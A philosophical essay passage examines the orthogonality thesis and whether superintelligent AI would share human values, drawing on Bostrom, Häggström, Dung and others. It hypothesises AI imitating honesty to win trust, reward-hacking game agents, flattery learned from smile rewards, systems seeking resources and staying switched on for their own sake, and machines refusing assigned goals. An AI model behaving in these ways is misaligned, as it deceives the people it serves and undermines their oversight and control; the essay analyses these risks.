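Häggström takes "better" to mean better for the agent's own goal. Moral realists think some things are right or wrong whatever anybody wants, so keeping a promise might simply be better, and a clever machine might discover this. But it could still have Go as its goal rather than morality. Häggström argues that intelligence guarantees good behaviour only if there are moral facts, every sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and every agent that knows them acts on them. He doubts this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall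 Order", but doesn't rule it out.

Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent favoured internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something necessarily has some motivation or reason to do it. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks the real share is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also hold a weaker version, in which the judgement guarantees motivation only in people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal.

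Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't protect us. Somebody could write excellent papers on ethics and feel no inclination to do what they recommend. Most strong internalists don't deny this, but say that such a person isn't making genuine moral judgments. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, they would conclude that it hadn't genuinely judged killing to be wrong, but that wouldn't have prevented the deaths. This is a good reply to internalism as a view about what counts as a moral judgment. The claim that understanding morality causes people to care about it is about how minds work, and needs separate evidence.

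Bostrom also says that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if moral facts exist, because an agent might plan perfectly yet lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts. Even a perfectly moral machine might not spare us. Häggström notes that if pleasure were the only good, such a machine would have reason to turn us into matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

### Moving people without sharing their values

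An AI may not have to care about people to win them over, so its charm may not be any protection against harmful goals. The applicant who invented a sick child didn't need to care about the official. She knew that he would sympathise with a worried parent and that he expected her to tell the truth. To understand a norm like honesty, a person has to be able to predict what others will count as breaking it and how they will react. Someone who is moved by the norm is less willing to break it, even when nobody would find out. A con man may understand honesty better than his victims do, because he has to know what would make them suspicious.

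Dung makes a similar distinction in reply to Müller and Cannon. The orthogonality thesis implies only that a superintelligence might not care about what one morally ought to do, even if it were better than anyone at working that out.

The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung quotes, suspects that understanding and caring are hard to separate. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may have a common root, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, removing an AI's moral sensitivity might also damage its ability to solve problems. But this evidence comes from human brains, and language models learn differently. They learn to predict text by both kind people and swindlers, so one model can write convincingly as either.

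Caring about something can still help a speaker. The café owner likes boats, so good questions about the official's photograph came easily to her. Somebody pretending to like boats would have to work out each question and might be too slow. For a mind with limited computing power, enjoying conversation may be the most efficient way to become good at it, though someone who enjoys company and takes an interest in everybody can still cheat them.

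Bostrom describes a case where an agent would benefit from acquiring a value that people have. Suppose a factory offers the paperclip machine 100,000 paperclips now in return for later work that will leave it with 30,000 fewer. The factory's managers can inspect the machine's goals and see that it would gain by refusing to do the work once it has the paperclips, so they won't deal with it. If it rewrites itself to keep promises for their own sake, and lets the managers verify this, it gains 70,000 paperclips. It then shares one of their values, though it adopted that value only to get more paperclips. But a café owner who can't inspect an AI's goals has to judge it by its behaviour, and a good enough imitation of honesty would win her trust just as well as real honesty.

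### Means that become ends

People sometimes come to want for its own sake what they first wanted as a means, as John Stuart Mill said of money. Training might do something similar to an AI. A program that gets points for making officials smile might end up seeking smiles even when it doesn't need a permit. If programs can learn to talk well only with the help of such intermediate rewards, those that talk well will tend to seek smiles for their own sake, and skill and final goals won't vary independently.

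Dung treats it as an open question whether broad intelligence can serve any goal. Engineers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, provided it isn't too rare. For example, some game-playing programs have learned to pursue a pointless goal with great skill, moving in circles to collect points instead of playing the game as intended. But we don't know whether such a variety of rewards could also be used to train the much wider abilities of a superintelligence.

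*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic. It argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to doubt that animals first became intelligent and then acquired values. But what a paperclip machine learned would also depend on its goal, so the argument doesn't show which values an intelligent system will have, or whether they will be good for anyone else.

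Means that become ends may also be dangerous. Resources and staying switched on are useful for almost any task, so a system trained on many tasks might come to pursue them for their own sake. Even a tendency to seek smiles could lead a system to flatter people instead of helping them.

### What is possible and what is likely

The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom's arguments don't establish the stronger claim that the word "orthogonal" can suggest, which is that a system's intelligence is no guide to its goals. Almost any height can go with almost any shoe size, for example, but tall people usually have big feet. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

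Suppose engineers build 1,000 superintelligent systems and, through hard work, make 990 of them care about people. The thesis is still true, because the other ten show that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. It would be equally true if 990 were hostile. The thesis therefore rebuts the claim that clever machines are bound to be good, but estimating the danger requires evidence about how training shapes goals.

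In 2012, Bostrom guessed that it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that valued only the decimals of pi than one that valued human welfare. Since then, engineers have built the most capable language models by first training them to imitate human text. It is no longer obvious that giving such a model pi as its only goal would be easier than giving it a rough concern for people.

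Reflection might also rule out some goals and leave others. Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we think of an agent's goal as changing while it reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the agent could settle on almost any goal, and if the Tall Order is right, it could settle on only one. There may instead be several. A reader in the forum discussion imagines an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent. Neither need change sides, because their loyalties come from history and not from an argument. But someone who believes that all suffering matters equally and still eats meat might have to give up the belief or stop eating meat. This middle position seems more plausible than either extreme, but it gives us no reason to think that the remaining goals would be good for us.

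### A definition with values in it

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, object to defining intelligence as skill at reaching whatever goals an agent has. A definition could instead include working out which goals are worth pursuing. An intelligent machine would then form its own view of the goals people gave it, and might refuse some. Whether we want machines that obey or machines that help us decide what to pursue is a question of values, and they argue that a purely instrumental definition already favours one answer. They also point out that calling something intelligent, like calling it healthy, both describes and evaluates it, and that definitions of intelligence influence what researchers try to build.

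*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) keeps the instrumental definition of intelligence. It uses "wisdom" to mean the questioning of goals, and proposes adding this to an AI as a separate layer. The resulting machine might behave exactly like the one that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues imagine. The only difference would be whether we count the part that questions goals as part of the machine's intelligence.

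Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly because the definition helps predict what a system will do. This is a good reason when we are asking whether a superintelligence might be dangerous, since a paperclip machine would be just as dangerous if we didn't call it intelligent. But it doesn't answer the worry about research, which is that if engineers test only how well a system achieves the goals they set, they may never find out how badly it judges which goals are worth having.

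However, a machine that could refuse goals isn't obviously safer. It might refuse to get a permit for the café as well as for a waste dump that would poison a river. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people affected to have a say in what counts as a good result, rather than leaving such decisions to the machine or its makers. The dump's neighbours would therefore be part of the discussion before anyone asked an AI how best to get it approved.
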